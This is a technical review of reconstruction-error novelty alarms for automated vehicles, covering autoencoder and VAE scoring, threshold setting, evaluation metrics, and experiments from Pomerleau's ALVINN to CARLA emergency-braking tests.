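# Reconstruction error as a whole-frame novelty signal for vehicle cameras and lidar

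## How a reconstruction-error alarm works

A reconstruction-error alarm is a safety monitor for automated vehicles. A neural network compresses each camera image or lidar sweep into a short description, then rebuilds the frame from that description. The monitor compares the rebuilt frame with the original and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Engineers train the network only on ordinary driving, known as nominal data, so it should rebuild familiar frames well and unfamiliar ones badly. Inputs unlike the nominal data are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD). Examples include fog, for a system that has only driven in sunshine, or an object that never appeared in the training frames. The monitor runs alongside the driving system and does not steer. After an alarm, a human driver may take over, or the vehicle may bring itself to a safe state.

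Developers limit their safety claims for a self-driving system to stated road, weather and traffic conditions, called its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that the training data rarely cover even this domain completely. They give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. A monitor trained on nominal frames can in principle react to both signs, because it measures how far a frame is from its training data and contains no description of the domain.

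### Why the driving network gives no reliable warning

Many perception networks attach a confidence to each output, but low confidence is an unreliable novelty alarm because confidence can be high even on inputs unlike the training data. In a classifier, confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax uses exponentials, so small differences between raw scores become large differences in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

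Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give a mathematical reason to expect this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each. Almost any input, if scaled up far enough, enters a region and stays there. As scaling continues, the gap between the top class's score and the others grows without limit, so the softmax probability approaches 1, even if the confidence is rescaled afterwards. The proof needs unbounded inputs, but pixel values have a fixed range. It therefore does not apply directly to camera images, for which the evidence comes from measurements.

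Some driving detectors also become less well calibrated in rain or at night. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the error rose from 0.2017 in clear weather to 0.2843 in rain. For another detector, it rose from 0.4383 in clear weather to 0.5790 at night. The error changed less for lightweight detectors that process the image in a single pass.

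Missed objects are harder to catch with confidence scores, because an object that the detector misses has no box and therefore no score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector, trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another, erred mostly by missing objects.

Confidence can still help rank inputs even where its face value misleads, because Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that novel inputs tend to receive lower confidence than familiar ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published results in which softmax confidence separates novel from familiar inputs well above chance. But a network that steers directly from camera images typically outputs only an angle, with no confidence score. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues,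 2019) describes a network trained on highways and then shown a narrow city street. It still produces steering angles, with no sign that anything has changed.

### What the monitor needs, and what it assumes

A monitor that learns from nominal data alone takes little work to set up. Developers don't have to label the frames, because each frame is its own training target. They also don't have to collect examples of novel conditions. Stocco and colleagues note that the monitor could hardly depend on such examples, since developers who had them would use them to train a better driving network. The monitor also needs no access to the driving network. It takes the same camera frames as input, so engineers can attach it to any driving system without modifying it.

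The drawback is that the method depends on its nominal data. Hodge and colleagues list clean and complete training data as a condition for methods of this family. If a foggy stretch is left in the recordings, the monitor treats fog as normal, and if a harmless tunnel is missing from them, it triggers false alarms. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, adds that two networks trained on the same data need not learn the same features. A frame that the monitor rebuilds badly may therefore be easy for the driving network, and one that it rebuilds well may be hard. The score measures how unusual the frame is for the monitor, so experiments have to establish its link to driving errors.

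### From frame to score

The standard tool is the autoencoder, which Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, traces to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. It has two parts, joined by a narrow passage:

1. The encoder takes a frame x, a list of n numbers, and computes a latent code z of q numbers, with q much smaller than n.
2. The decoder takes only the code z and computes a rebuilt frame x′ with the original n numbers.
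3. Training adjusts both parts until the average difference between x and x′ over the nominal frames, the training loss, is as small as possible.

The narrow passage matters because a network with enough room could simply copy its input, and it would copy novel frames as well as familiar ones. Michelucci shows the effect of narrowing it with images of handwritten digits, each 784 pixels. A code of 64 numbers gives good copies, and a code of 16 gives legible ones. With 8 numbers, some digits come back wrong, such as a 4 that comes back as a 9. The decoder fills in what the code leaves out with patterns from its training, and a reconstruction alarm relies on the same effect when the input is an unfamiliar kind of road scene.

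Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the difference between x and x′ becomes the score. The usual measure is the mean squared error. For an image of width W and height H with C colour channels, Stocco and colleagues write it as

d(x, x′) = (1 / (W·H·C)) · Σ (x(i, j, c) − x′(i, j, c))²

where the sum runs over every column i, row j and channel c. A colour image of 200 by 66 pixels, the size that their driving networks receive, contributes 39,600 squared differences to one number.

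Suppose a grey image has four pixels with values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. An autoencoder trained on similar scenes might return (0.25, 0.4, 0.55, 0.8). The squared differences are 0.0025, 0, 0.0025 and 0, and their mean is 0.00125. If the scene is unlike those it was trained on, the autoencoder might instead return 0.5 for every pixel. The squared differences are then 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, and their mean is 0.05, forty times as high.

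Neither number is the probability that something is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against reading reconstruction error that way, because an expressive autoencoder can sometimes rebuild a novel input with low error.

### The variational autoencoder and the likelihood score

A variational autoencoder (VAE) puts the method on a probabilistic footing. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the code itself is a random draw from that distribution. Training also holds the distribution close to a fixed prior, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set out the objective, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). In the form most useful here, training maximises

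ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original frame, given codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z | x). The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z). For Gaussian codes, the particle-physics paper *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) gives the exact formula as ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), summed over the numbers in the code. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the divergence, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 1 adds 2.

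If the decoder's output is the centre of a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation s for every pixel, the reconstruction term, which is the negative log-likelihood of the frame given its code, equals the sum of squared differences divided by 2s², plus a constant. With s = 0.1, the good reconstruction in the four-pixel example contributes 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25 and the flat one 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. The two frames rank in the same order as under mean squared error. The choice of s still matters in training because it sets the weight of reconstruction against divergence, as *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains.

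A monitor can also use the negative of the whole objective, the ELBO, as its score. Kingma and Welling show that the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the frame. The negative ELBO is therefore an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. A high value suggests an improbable frame but doesn't prove it, because the gap between the two quantities depends on how well the encoder handles that frame. An encoder trained without fog may produce a poor code for a foggy frame, and that alone would raise the score. This matters little for an alarm, but it makes the score an imprecise measure of probability.

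### Setting the threshold

Engineers set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on nominal frames and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 1%. The threshold is then the 99% quantile of the scores, the value that 99% of nominal frames do not exceed. Frames kept out of training are better for this because a network usually reconstructs its training frames slightly better than new ones. Stocco and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution to the scores and take the quantile from that distribution.

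At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame produces 360 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, though they would come in clusters because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Stocco and colleagues therefore average the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that a single odd frame does not set off the alarm.

The quantile sets the false-alarm rate on nominal driving. The calculation uses no novel frames, so the share of novel frames that the alarm will catch is unknown until it is tested.

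### Measuring the alarm

Such a test sorts the cases into four groups: true positives (TP), real cases that raise an alarm; false negatives (FN), real cases that do not; false positives (FP), harmless cases that raise one; and true negatives (TN), harmless cases that do not. One result from Stocco and colleagues serves as an illustration. They drove a simulated car through rain, snow, fog and darkness and divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. A window counted as a real case if a misbehaviour, meaning a crash or a departure from the road, followed shortly after it. For one steering network, a VAE monitor with its threshold set for 5% false alarms gave these figures:

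| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 149 / 196 = 0.76 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 304 / 2,274 = 0.13 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 149 / 453 = 0.33 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the dangerous windows, but two thirds of its alarms were false. The false positive rate was also well above the threshold's 5% target, although it stayed at 4.2% in nominal conditions. Part of that gap depends on what counts as a false alarm. If the car drives safely through fog, an alarm is false when the aim is to predict misbehaviour but correct when the aim is to detect novelty.

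All three measures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC does not. It is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate over all thresholds, and it equals the probability that a random novel case scores higher than a random nominal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if the nominal scores are 1, 2 and 4 and the novel scores are 3 and 5, the novel score is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

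AUROC makes an alarm for rare events look better than it is, as both Hendrycks and Gimpel and *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) point out. The monitor in the table reached an AUROC of 0.902 even though most of its alarms were false. If dangerous windows had been ten times rarer, with the same true and false positive rates, only about one alarm in twenty would have been real. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers state a requirement as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. Many papers report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but some, including *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), count nominal inputs as the positives. Their figure is therefore the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar when 95% of nominal inputs are accepted.

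### New conditions, new content

Novelty on the road comes in two forms. Covariate shift is a change in conditions that alters how the whole scene looks but not what the objects in it are. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained by day and deployed after dark. Semantic shift introduces something for which the training data had no category, such as an unknown kind of road sign. The two may call for different responses. A blurred sign and a sign of an unknown type are both unfamiliar, but cleaning the lens helps only with the blurred one.

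Whether a monitor should output a single score or a pixel map depends partly on the kind of anomaly it has to detect. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, separate domain-level anomalies, which are large and constant shifts in appearance, from object-level anomalies. Many of the object-level methods in their survey produce a pixel map, which gives each point of the image its own anomaly score. In the four-pixel example, the map for the flat reconstruction is (0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.09). A whole-frame score averages this to 0.05 and discards the location. Little is lost when fog or darkness alters nearly every pixel, but an unknown object may occupy only a small patch, and averaging dilutes its error. The same choice exists for lidar once software has laid out the sweep as a grid of distances. To serve as an alarm, a pixel map also needs a rule for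 how many high-scoring pixels, and where on the road, justify stopping the car.

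## The first reconstruction monitors on vehicles and robots, 1992 to 2017

By 1992, reconstruction error was in use on a road vehicle, Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab, a Chevrolet van with cameras and on-board computers. A small neural network named ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the van. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes how he built ALVINN and estimated when to trust its steering.

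### A steering network that also rebuilds its input

ALVINN received a camera image of 30 rows and 32 columns, or 960 values. A single layer of hidden units, between input and output, connected these values to 30 output units, each representing a steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. Five hidden units were enough to drive in a variety of situations. The network learned from several hundred images recorded while a person drove a quarter to half a mile in about three minutes. After such brief training, a network could handle only the kind of road it had seen, and on other kinds it still produced a steering direction, often a wrong one.

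Pomerleau first tried to estimate reliability from the shape of the steering output. On a familiar road the 30 output units formed one sharp peak, and at an intersection they could form two. The distance from an ideal peak tracked the steering error well, but it missed some novel scenes. In one artificial image of a two-lane road, a long section of the right-hand lane marker was missing, and the output was slightly closer to the ideal peak than for the complete road. Steering straight ahead was reasonable, but a gap in the marker may be an exit that the vehicle should take, and the output did not indicate this possibility. Pomerleau also knew that output shape had worked badly in other fields. Linden and Kindermann had reported in 1989 that digit classifiers often assigned random patterns unambiguously to one digit, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found much the same in 2016.

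He therefore compared the image with what the hidden units had retained of it, and tried three ways of rebuilding the image. The first, network inversion, started from an ideal steering output and searched for an input that would produce it. This failed because many road images require the same steering. When he trained a network on two artificial roads that were in different positions but both required driving straight ahead, inversion returned the two roads superimposed. The second method froze the hidden activations and ran them backwards through the input weights. It separated more scenes, but a network trained only to steer may give two roads the same hidden activations, and no method can then tell them apart.

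In the third method, Pomerleau changed the training by adding a second output array of 30 by 32 units, one for each input pixel, connected to the same hidden units that steered. The network was now trained to output both the person's steering direction and the input image. To rebuild the image, the hidden units had to encode differences between roads that they could have ignored if trained only to steer. When the network received the road with the missing marker, its reconstruction included the full marker, as in its training images. The difference between the input and the reconstruction showed where the gap was.

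### The correlation score

Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), a conference paper on the version with two output arrays, defines reliability as the correlation coefficient between the input image I and the rebuilt image R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean(I·R) − mean(I) · mean(R)) / (σ_I · σ_R)

Here mean(I·R) is the average of the products of corresponding pixels, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two images. A value of 1 means the two images have the same pattern, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ, which ranges from 0 to 2.

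Pomerleau preferred correlation to Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, because correlation ignores differences in average brightness and contrast, which can occur between the two images even when the scene is familiar. If the network reconstructs the earlier four-pixel image (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) as (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7), it returns the same ramp with half the contrast and a slightly higher average. The mean squared error is 0.015, twelve times that of the good reconstruction in the earlier example, but the correlation is exactly 1, so the correlation-based reconstruction error is zero.

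This property also means that the correlation error can miss a change in lighting. If a network trained in bright sunshine rebuilt a dusk scene with every edge in place but with the brightness of noon, the error would again be zero. This mattered little for ALVINN, because Pomerleau wanted to know whether the network had found the road.

### The test on a widening road

The main test used a quarter mile of road that began as a single-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The network had learned on single-lane images. At each point Pomerleau measured the steering error, the difference in curvature between the turn that the network chose and the one that a person made, and compared it with the reconstruction error. The two curves had a correlation of 0.92. His thesis gives figures for the other methods on the same road:

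| Network | How it rebuilt the image | Reconstruction error against steering error | Output shape against steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to steer | Hidden activations run backwards | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Trained to steer and to rebuild | Second output array | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Without the second array, reconstruction predicted steering errors less well than output shape did, and adding the array put it ahead by only 0.02. Pomerleau traced part of the weaker result in the first row to a left turn that was sharper than most in the training set. The network steered through it correctly, but the reconstruction error rose because the turn was unusual.

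The 0.92 correlation comes from one network on one road with one large change. Two curves that are both low on the single-lane part and both high on the two-lane part will correlate strongly even if they disagree from frame to frame within each part. The test is therefore good evidence that the score responded to the change of road type, but weaker evidence that it could rank individual frames by how badly the network would steer.

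### Speed, intersections and the choice of network

The Navlab van used the score to control its speed, driving faster when the network rebuilt the road well. The score also helped to locate the van on a rough map. When the map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in reconstruction error confirmed that the van had reached it, and the planning software could correct its estimate of the van's position.

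The third use was to choose between networks. Pomerleau trained one network on single-lane roads and another on two-lane roads, then ran both on the same images. Each had a low error on its own kind of road and a high one on the other. The system ran several such networks in parallel and steered with the most reliable one, which let it drive the Navlab on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Engineers could add a network for a new kind of road without retraining the others. Pomerleau also noted that the score measures each network by itself, whereas earlier methods for combining networks only ranked them against each other. The score could therefore show that the system needed a new network because none of the existing ones suited the current road.

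That last use is the closest to a modern novelty alarm. It is the only one that needs a fixed threshold between familiar and novel, because the others set a graded speed or compare two networks.

### Why it worked, and what worried Pomerleau

Pomerleau attributed the result to the network's few hidden units and the narrow range of situations it learned from. In training, the units came to represent recurring features, such as road edges and lane markers. He compared them to the hidden units of a linear autoencoder, which keep only the principal components of the training images (the patterns along which they vary most) and so cannot reveal that an image is novel if it is made up of the same patterns. The narrow training limits how far the result generalizes, because a network trained on every kind of road at once would have needed more units and found fewer roads unusual.

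Pomerleau's main worry was that rebuilding the whole image could make the steering worse, because the shared hidden units would have to encode details irrelevant to steering. He had seen no such effect in his tests. Gluck, who modelled learning in the brain, had also told him that training a network to rebuild its input often improved its performance on new data. Pomerleau proposed giving each task its own hidden units if reconstruction did interfere with steering, but he did not know whether the reconstruction error would still predict steering errors if the tasks no longer shared them.

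A second difficulty, described in Pomerleau's thesis, is that the method assumes a more unusual image means less reliable steering, so it can underrate the network's reliability when the novelty is irrelevant to the task. Output shape, by contrast, tends to overrate it in novel scenes. Pomerleau suggested that combining the two scores might be most accurate. He also thought the difference image could identify the kind of novelty, since the network rebuilt two roads on top of each other at a fork, but he had not yet used it this way.

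### Novelty detection without a driving task

Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, stated the principle for classification in general. A classifier normally learns a boundary between two classes from examples of both. They trained an autoencoder on examples of the positive class only, then classified an input as positive if the autoencoder rebuilt it accurately and as negative otherwise. Their system, Hippo, grew out of Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Pomerleau had also cited this model.

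*Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks* reports that the autoencoder classified more accurately than a conventional network on two of three real-world problems and equally well on the third. For a vehicle monitor, the positive class is ordinary driving.

### A separate autoencoder for a fast robot

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied the principle to a camera-guided robot that had to move fast through unmapped places. Conventional planners are slow there. They repeatedly plan a short way ahead, and to be safe they must choose only paths known to stay free of collisions indefinitely. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy explain in an earlier paper that planners often meet this condition by ensuring that the robot can always make an emergency stop. The robot must then drive as if any unseen space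 might hold an obstacle.

A learned model can relax this rule. In his doctoral thesis *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), Richter trained a model to predict the probability that an action would end in a collision, even if the action would take the robot beyond what it can currently see. Using these predictions instead of the conventional safety rule, a robot travelled up to twice as fast as it did with conventional planners, without colliding. He then adapted the method to neural networks that work on raw camera images, because images give information about a scene well beyond the range at which a robot can measure its geometry accurately.

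A network may predict a low risk of collision even in a kind of place it has never seen. Richter and Roy judged that the usual remedies, such as training several networks and measuring how far they disagree, may not give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. They used an autoencoder to recognise novel images. The robot relied on the collision predictions when the image was familiar and reverted to the safe planner's cautious behaviour when it was novel.

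Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang rebuilt Richter and Roy's autoencoder for a comparison and describe it in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021). It was an ordinary feedforward network that scored each image by its mean squared pixel error. Richter and Roy set their threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors, which a few odd images hardly affect. Japkowicz and her colleagues had based theirs on the largest error for any single training example, so one odd example could raise the threshold for all later inputs.

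In familiar kinds of environment the robot navigated 50% faster than with the safe planner alone. In novel ones it fell back to the cautious behaviour and collected images for further training. A self-supervised procedure labelled these images, so no person had to mark which situations led to collisions. Richter reports that the robot could also start without any training, driving cautiously at first and gaining speed as more kinds of environment became familiar. A false alarm slowed the robot, but a missed alarm left it travelling fast on a prediction with no basis in its training.

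It is less certain how novel an image must be to trigger the fallback. Richter and Roy trained the autoencoder on handwritten digits and showed it letters in unusual fonts, which it flagged as novel. Rausch and colleagues reproduced this result but argue that it depends on the large difference in structure between digits and letters. Two street scenes can look nearly the same even when only one has pedestrians at the crossing.

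### What separation changed

Separating the autoencoder from the task network removed the interference Pomerleau had worried about. The collision network could discard any detail that did not help it predict collisions, and the autoencoder could be whatever size novelty detection required. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) groups Richter and Roy's design with monitors added to a finished task network. It also describes a network trained jointly to classify and reconstruct its input, so the shared design remained in use.

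Using a separate autoencoder loosened the link between the novelty score and the task. In ALVINN, a bad reconstruction meant that the units used for steering had failed to capture the scene. In Richter and Roy's robot, it meant only that a second network had failed to do so, and that network shared nothing with the collision network except training images. If engineers retrain the collision network on new places but not the autoencoder, the robot will slow down where it no longer needs to. If they retrain only the autoencoder, the robot will drive fast on unreliable predictions.

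Pomerleau had asked whether reconstruction error would still predict the task network's errors after such a separation. The 50% gain leaves this question open because it is a gain in speed, measured in places familiar to both networks. Answering it requires comparing alarms with actual mistakes in unfamiliar places, as Pomerleau had done on his quarter mile of road.

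## Variational autoencoders on driving cameras, 2018 to 2022

Richter and Roy's plain autoencoder returned one reconstruction and one error for each image. A variational autoencoder gives a monitor a likelihood score and can also produce several reconstructions of the same frame, because each draw from the encoder's distribution yields a slightly different code. Differences among these reconstructions indicate the model's uncertainty about the scene.

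In 2018 Amini and colleagues built a VAE into an end-to-end steering network, so that one network both steered and reconstructed its input, as in Pomerleau's ALVINN. Other groups trained the VAE separately from the driving network, as Richter and Roy had done with their autoencoder.

### Likelihood on a model car

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, recorded a remote-controlled car driving through several buildings. They trained a VAE on 53,018 colour images of 64 by 36 pixels from one building and tested it on 29,138 images from another, with different corridor widths, floors and walls. The negative log-likelihoods of the two sets overlapped so widely that they barely distinguished the buildings. Later researchers looked for the cause in how such models score plain images.

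A second network predicted how soon the car would collide. McAllister and colleagues used the recorded drives to compare rules for when the car should ask a person for help, assuming that help always prevents the crash. A good rule prevents many crashes while letting the car drive itself most of the time.

| Rule for asking for help | Crashes averted at 50% autonomy | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
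| VAE likelihood alone | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Collision predictor | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Collision predictor and VAE likelihood | 81.3% | 62.0% | 7.6% |
| Collision predictor on VAE reconstructions | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Several collision predictors | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Several collision predictors on VAE reconstructions | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

A car that asked for help at random half the time would avert about half of its crashes. The likelihood rule averted fewer than a quarter, so most images from just before a crash must have scored as more familiar than the average image. Adding the likelihood to the collision predictor also made the predictor's rule worse.

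Like Pomerleau, McAllister and colleagues expected a novelty score to make a robot too cautious when the novelty has no bearing on the task. A robot trained under white ceilings can drive just as well under black ones, but the black ceiling raises the score. They therefore used the VAE to rebuild inputs instead of rejecting them. The VAE produces several versions of each unfamiliar image, all resembling the training building because the decoder has only learned to produce scenes from there. The collision predictor processes each version. The car requests help if μ − βσ is below two seconds, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted times to collision, so a larger β makes it request help more often.

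An unusual floor colour disappears in the rebuilt images, so the predictions agree. An unfamiliar obstacle may be rebuilt as several different things, so the predictions disagree and the uncertainty σ rises. In a simulated corridor, σ rose when a traffic cone, which was not in the training data, was in view. A single reconstruction could not provide this warning. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a foreign traffic sign that means stop but most resembles a familiar sign that means go.

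The gain on the real car was small. Reconstruction added 1.8 percentage points to the best set of predictors at 50% autonomy and subtracted 1.2 points at 90%. The method also relies on an encoder to describe images unlike any it has processed, and McAllister and colleagues offer no guarantee that it will do so correctly. If every reconstruction left out the obstacle, the predictions would agree and the car would keep driving.

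### Perfect scores in a simulator

The likelihood score did far better on simulated roads. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) trained a VAE on roughly 8,000 images of a sunny highway from the driving simulator Pro-SiVIC, scaled down to 320 by 192 pixels. Their supervisor is a monitor that raises an alarm and then hands control to a simpler system without machine learning. They tested it on 787 further highway images, the same images with fog added, and 488 city scenes. The score, the negative ELBO, separated both the fog and the city images from the clear highway images with an AUROC of 1.

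Henriksson and colleagues also plotted the scores and found that those of the city scenes were closer to the highway scores than those of the fog scenes were. AUROC cannot show this difference, because it reaches its maximum whenever two groups of scores don't overlap, however narrow the gap. A narrow gap leaves less room for error when engineers set the threshold, and slightly more varied highway scenes might close it.

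Distinguishing highway from city is probably an easy test. The two scenes differ over most of the image, and a cruder measure, such as average colour, might have separated them as well. Henriksson and colleagues did not compare the VAE with such a measure. They present the result as a demonstration of how to evaluate monitors and do not claim that it is ready for use in a safety argument. Their framework also defines harder cases from real video, with daylight driving as the nominal data and night or rain as the novelty, but they report VAE results only for the simulator.

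### The same simulator and real traffic

Kratz (2019) tested detectors on simulated and real road images in *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, a master's thesis from the same research project. The simulated images again showed a sunny highway, the same highway in fog, and a city. The real ones came from Dr(eye)ve, a collection of 74 five-minute drives. Kratz trained on 6,000 frames of sunny highways and countryside from five of these drives, then tested on 600 other frames from the same five drives, 600 novel frames showing rain, and 600 showing a city centre. All images measured 256 by 256 pixels.

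The three detectors in the comparison all contain an autoencoder, but each has its own score:

- ALOCC trains the autoencoder against a second network, a discriminator that learns to tell rebuilt images from originals. The discriminator's output for the rebuilt image provides the score.
- Deep SVDD takes a trained encoder and trains it further to place all nominal frames near one central point. The score is a new frame's distance from that point.
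- GPND holds the latent codes close to a Gaussian, as a VAE does, and estimates the probability that a frame belongs to the nominal data.

Kratz also scored every frame by the reconstruction error of each detector's autoencoder. The table gives the AUROC for both scores.

| Detector and score | Simulated fog | Simulated city | Real rain | Real city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOCC, own score | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
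| ALOCC, reconstruction error | 0.330 | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| Deep SVDD, own score | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.807 | 0.781 |
| Deep SVDD, reconstruction error | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.748 | 0.948 |
| GPND, own score | 0.955 | 0.021 | 0.427 | 0.385 |
| GPND, reconstruction error | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.514 | 0.486 |

ALOCC's own score was almost perfect in the simulator and no better than chance on real roads. GPND rated nearly every simulated city frame as more familiar than the highway. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.979 on the city frames but would ruin the result for fog. Kratz concludes that such a score is unsafe because engineers cannot know in advance which kind of novelty the vehicle will meet.

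How well reconstruction error detected novelty also depended heavily on how the autoencoder was trained. In Kratz's tests on simulated fog, its score ranged from 0.330 with ALOCC's autoencoder, which is worse than chance, to 0.969 with Deep SVDD's. Kratz gave the three autoencoders the same layers for each set of images, so the differences come mainly from their training objectives. Henriksson and colleagues' VAE had scored 1 on fog from the same simulator.

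Kratz attributes the weaker results on real roads to the greater variety of the images, which came from several drives in different places, while the simulated images came from a single run. Kratz left out Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection from 100,000 drives, after initial trials suggested it would be harder still.

Even the good result of 0.948 on the real city may overstate how well the method works. Kratz took five frames a second from the nominal videos and divided them at random between training and testing, so most nominal test frames had near-copies in the training set. The city frames came from other drives, so the detector could have responded partly to an unfamiliar drive rather than to the city itself.

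In *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (2022), Mosin, Staron and colleagues tested several autoencoders, training settings and colour treatments on two simulated datasets. Performance again varied from one experiment to the next. Some results were promising, but the researchers called for tests on real data before anyone relies on such detectors in a car.

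### Several reconstructions of one frame

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to make the alarm steadier by collecting more evidence before raising it. They tested the method on an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle from the camera image, and a second controlled the brakes. They trained a VAE on the 8,160 images used to train the distance network and kept 2,040 others for calibration.

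The monitor handles each new frame as follows:

1. The monitor draws N codes from the encoder's distribution, for example ten, and decodes each into a rebuilt frame.
2. It computes the squared error between the original and each rebuilt frame.
3. It converts each error into a p-value, the share of calibration frames with an error at least as large. This is the conformal step, and it ensures that a nominal frame receives a p-value below 0.01 only about 1% of the time.
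4. It combines the N p-values into one number, M = ∫ ∏ ε·p^(ε−1) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1. M is large when many of the p-values are small.
5. It adds the logarithm of M to a running total and subtracts a constant δ, never letting the total fall below zero. An alarm follows when the total exceeds a threshold τ.

One of their settings was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If all ten p-values are 0.5, the natural logarithm of M is about −1.6 and the total stays at zero. If all ten are 0.01, the logarithm is about 19, so each frame adds 13 to the total. The alarm then comes after about 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds at the system's 20 frames a second.

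The ten reconstructions provide less evidence than ten separate observations because they all come from the same frame. In one ordinary test run, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly, and the p-values fell and M rose until the sign was out of view. The conformal step limits how often a single p-value is small, but it does not directly limit how often the running total exceeds its threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames.

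For the rain test, the car approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. CARLA has a rain setting from 0 to 100 that changes only the image, not tyre grip. The training frames had values up to 20. The rain increased gradually during each test run, staying below 20 in 108 runs and exceeding it in the other 92. In one of the wetter runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

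The monitor raised an alarm in all 92 of these runs. Across six settings, it gave either zero or two false alarms in the 108 nominal runs. On average, the alarm came 17.6 to 19.8 frames after the rain setting passed 20, which is just under one second, or about 25 metres of driving. Even at the steepest increase, half a point per frame, the rain setting would have reached only about 30 by then, so the monitor reacted to rain not much heavier than in training.

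The false-alarm result is less certain because it comes from only 108 runs. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be nearly 3% per run. A run lasts about seven seconds, so that rate would mean around 14 false alarms per hour of such driving.

The second test used a steering controller that comes with CARLA and was trained on 14 hours of human driving. Earlier researchers had found that an attacker could paint black lines on the road to make this controller follow a chosen path. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the VAE on 506 images without such lines and kept 127 for calibration. They then ran 105 attacks on a right-hand corner. The car crashed in 69, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 105.

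The other 36 alarms came in runs without a crash and would count as false if the aim were to predict crashes. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell the two cases apart from the images alone, and whether an attacker could design lines that deceive the monitor as well as the controller. They also give no false-alarm rate for this controller on roads without painted lines.

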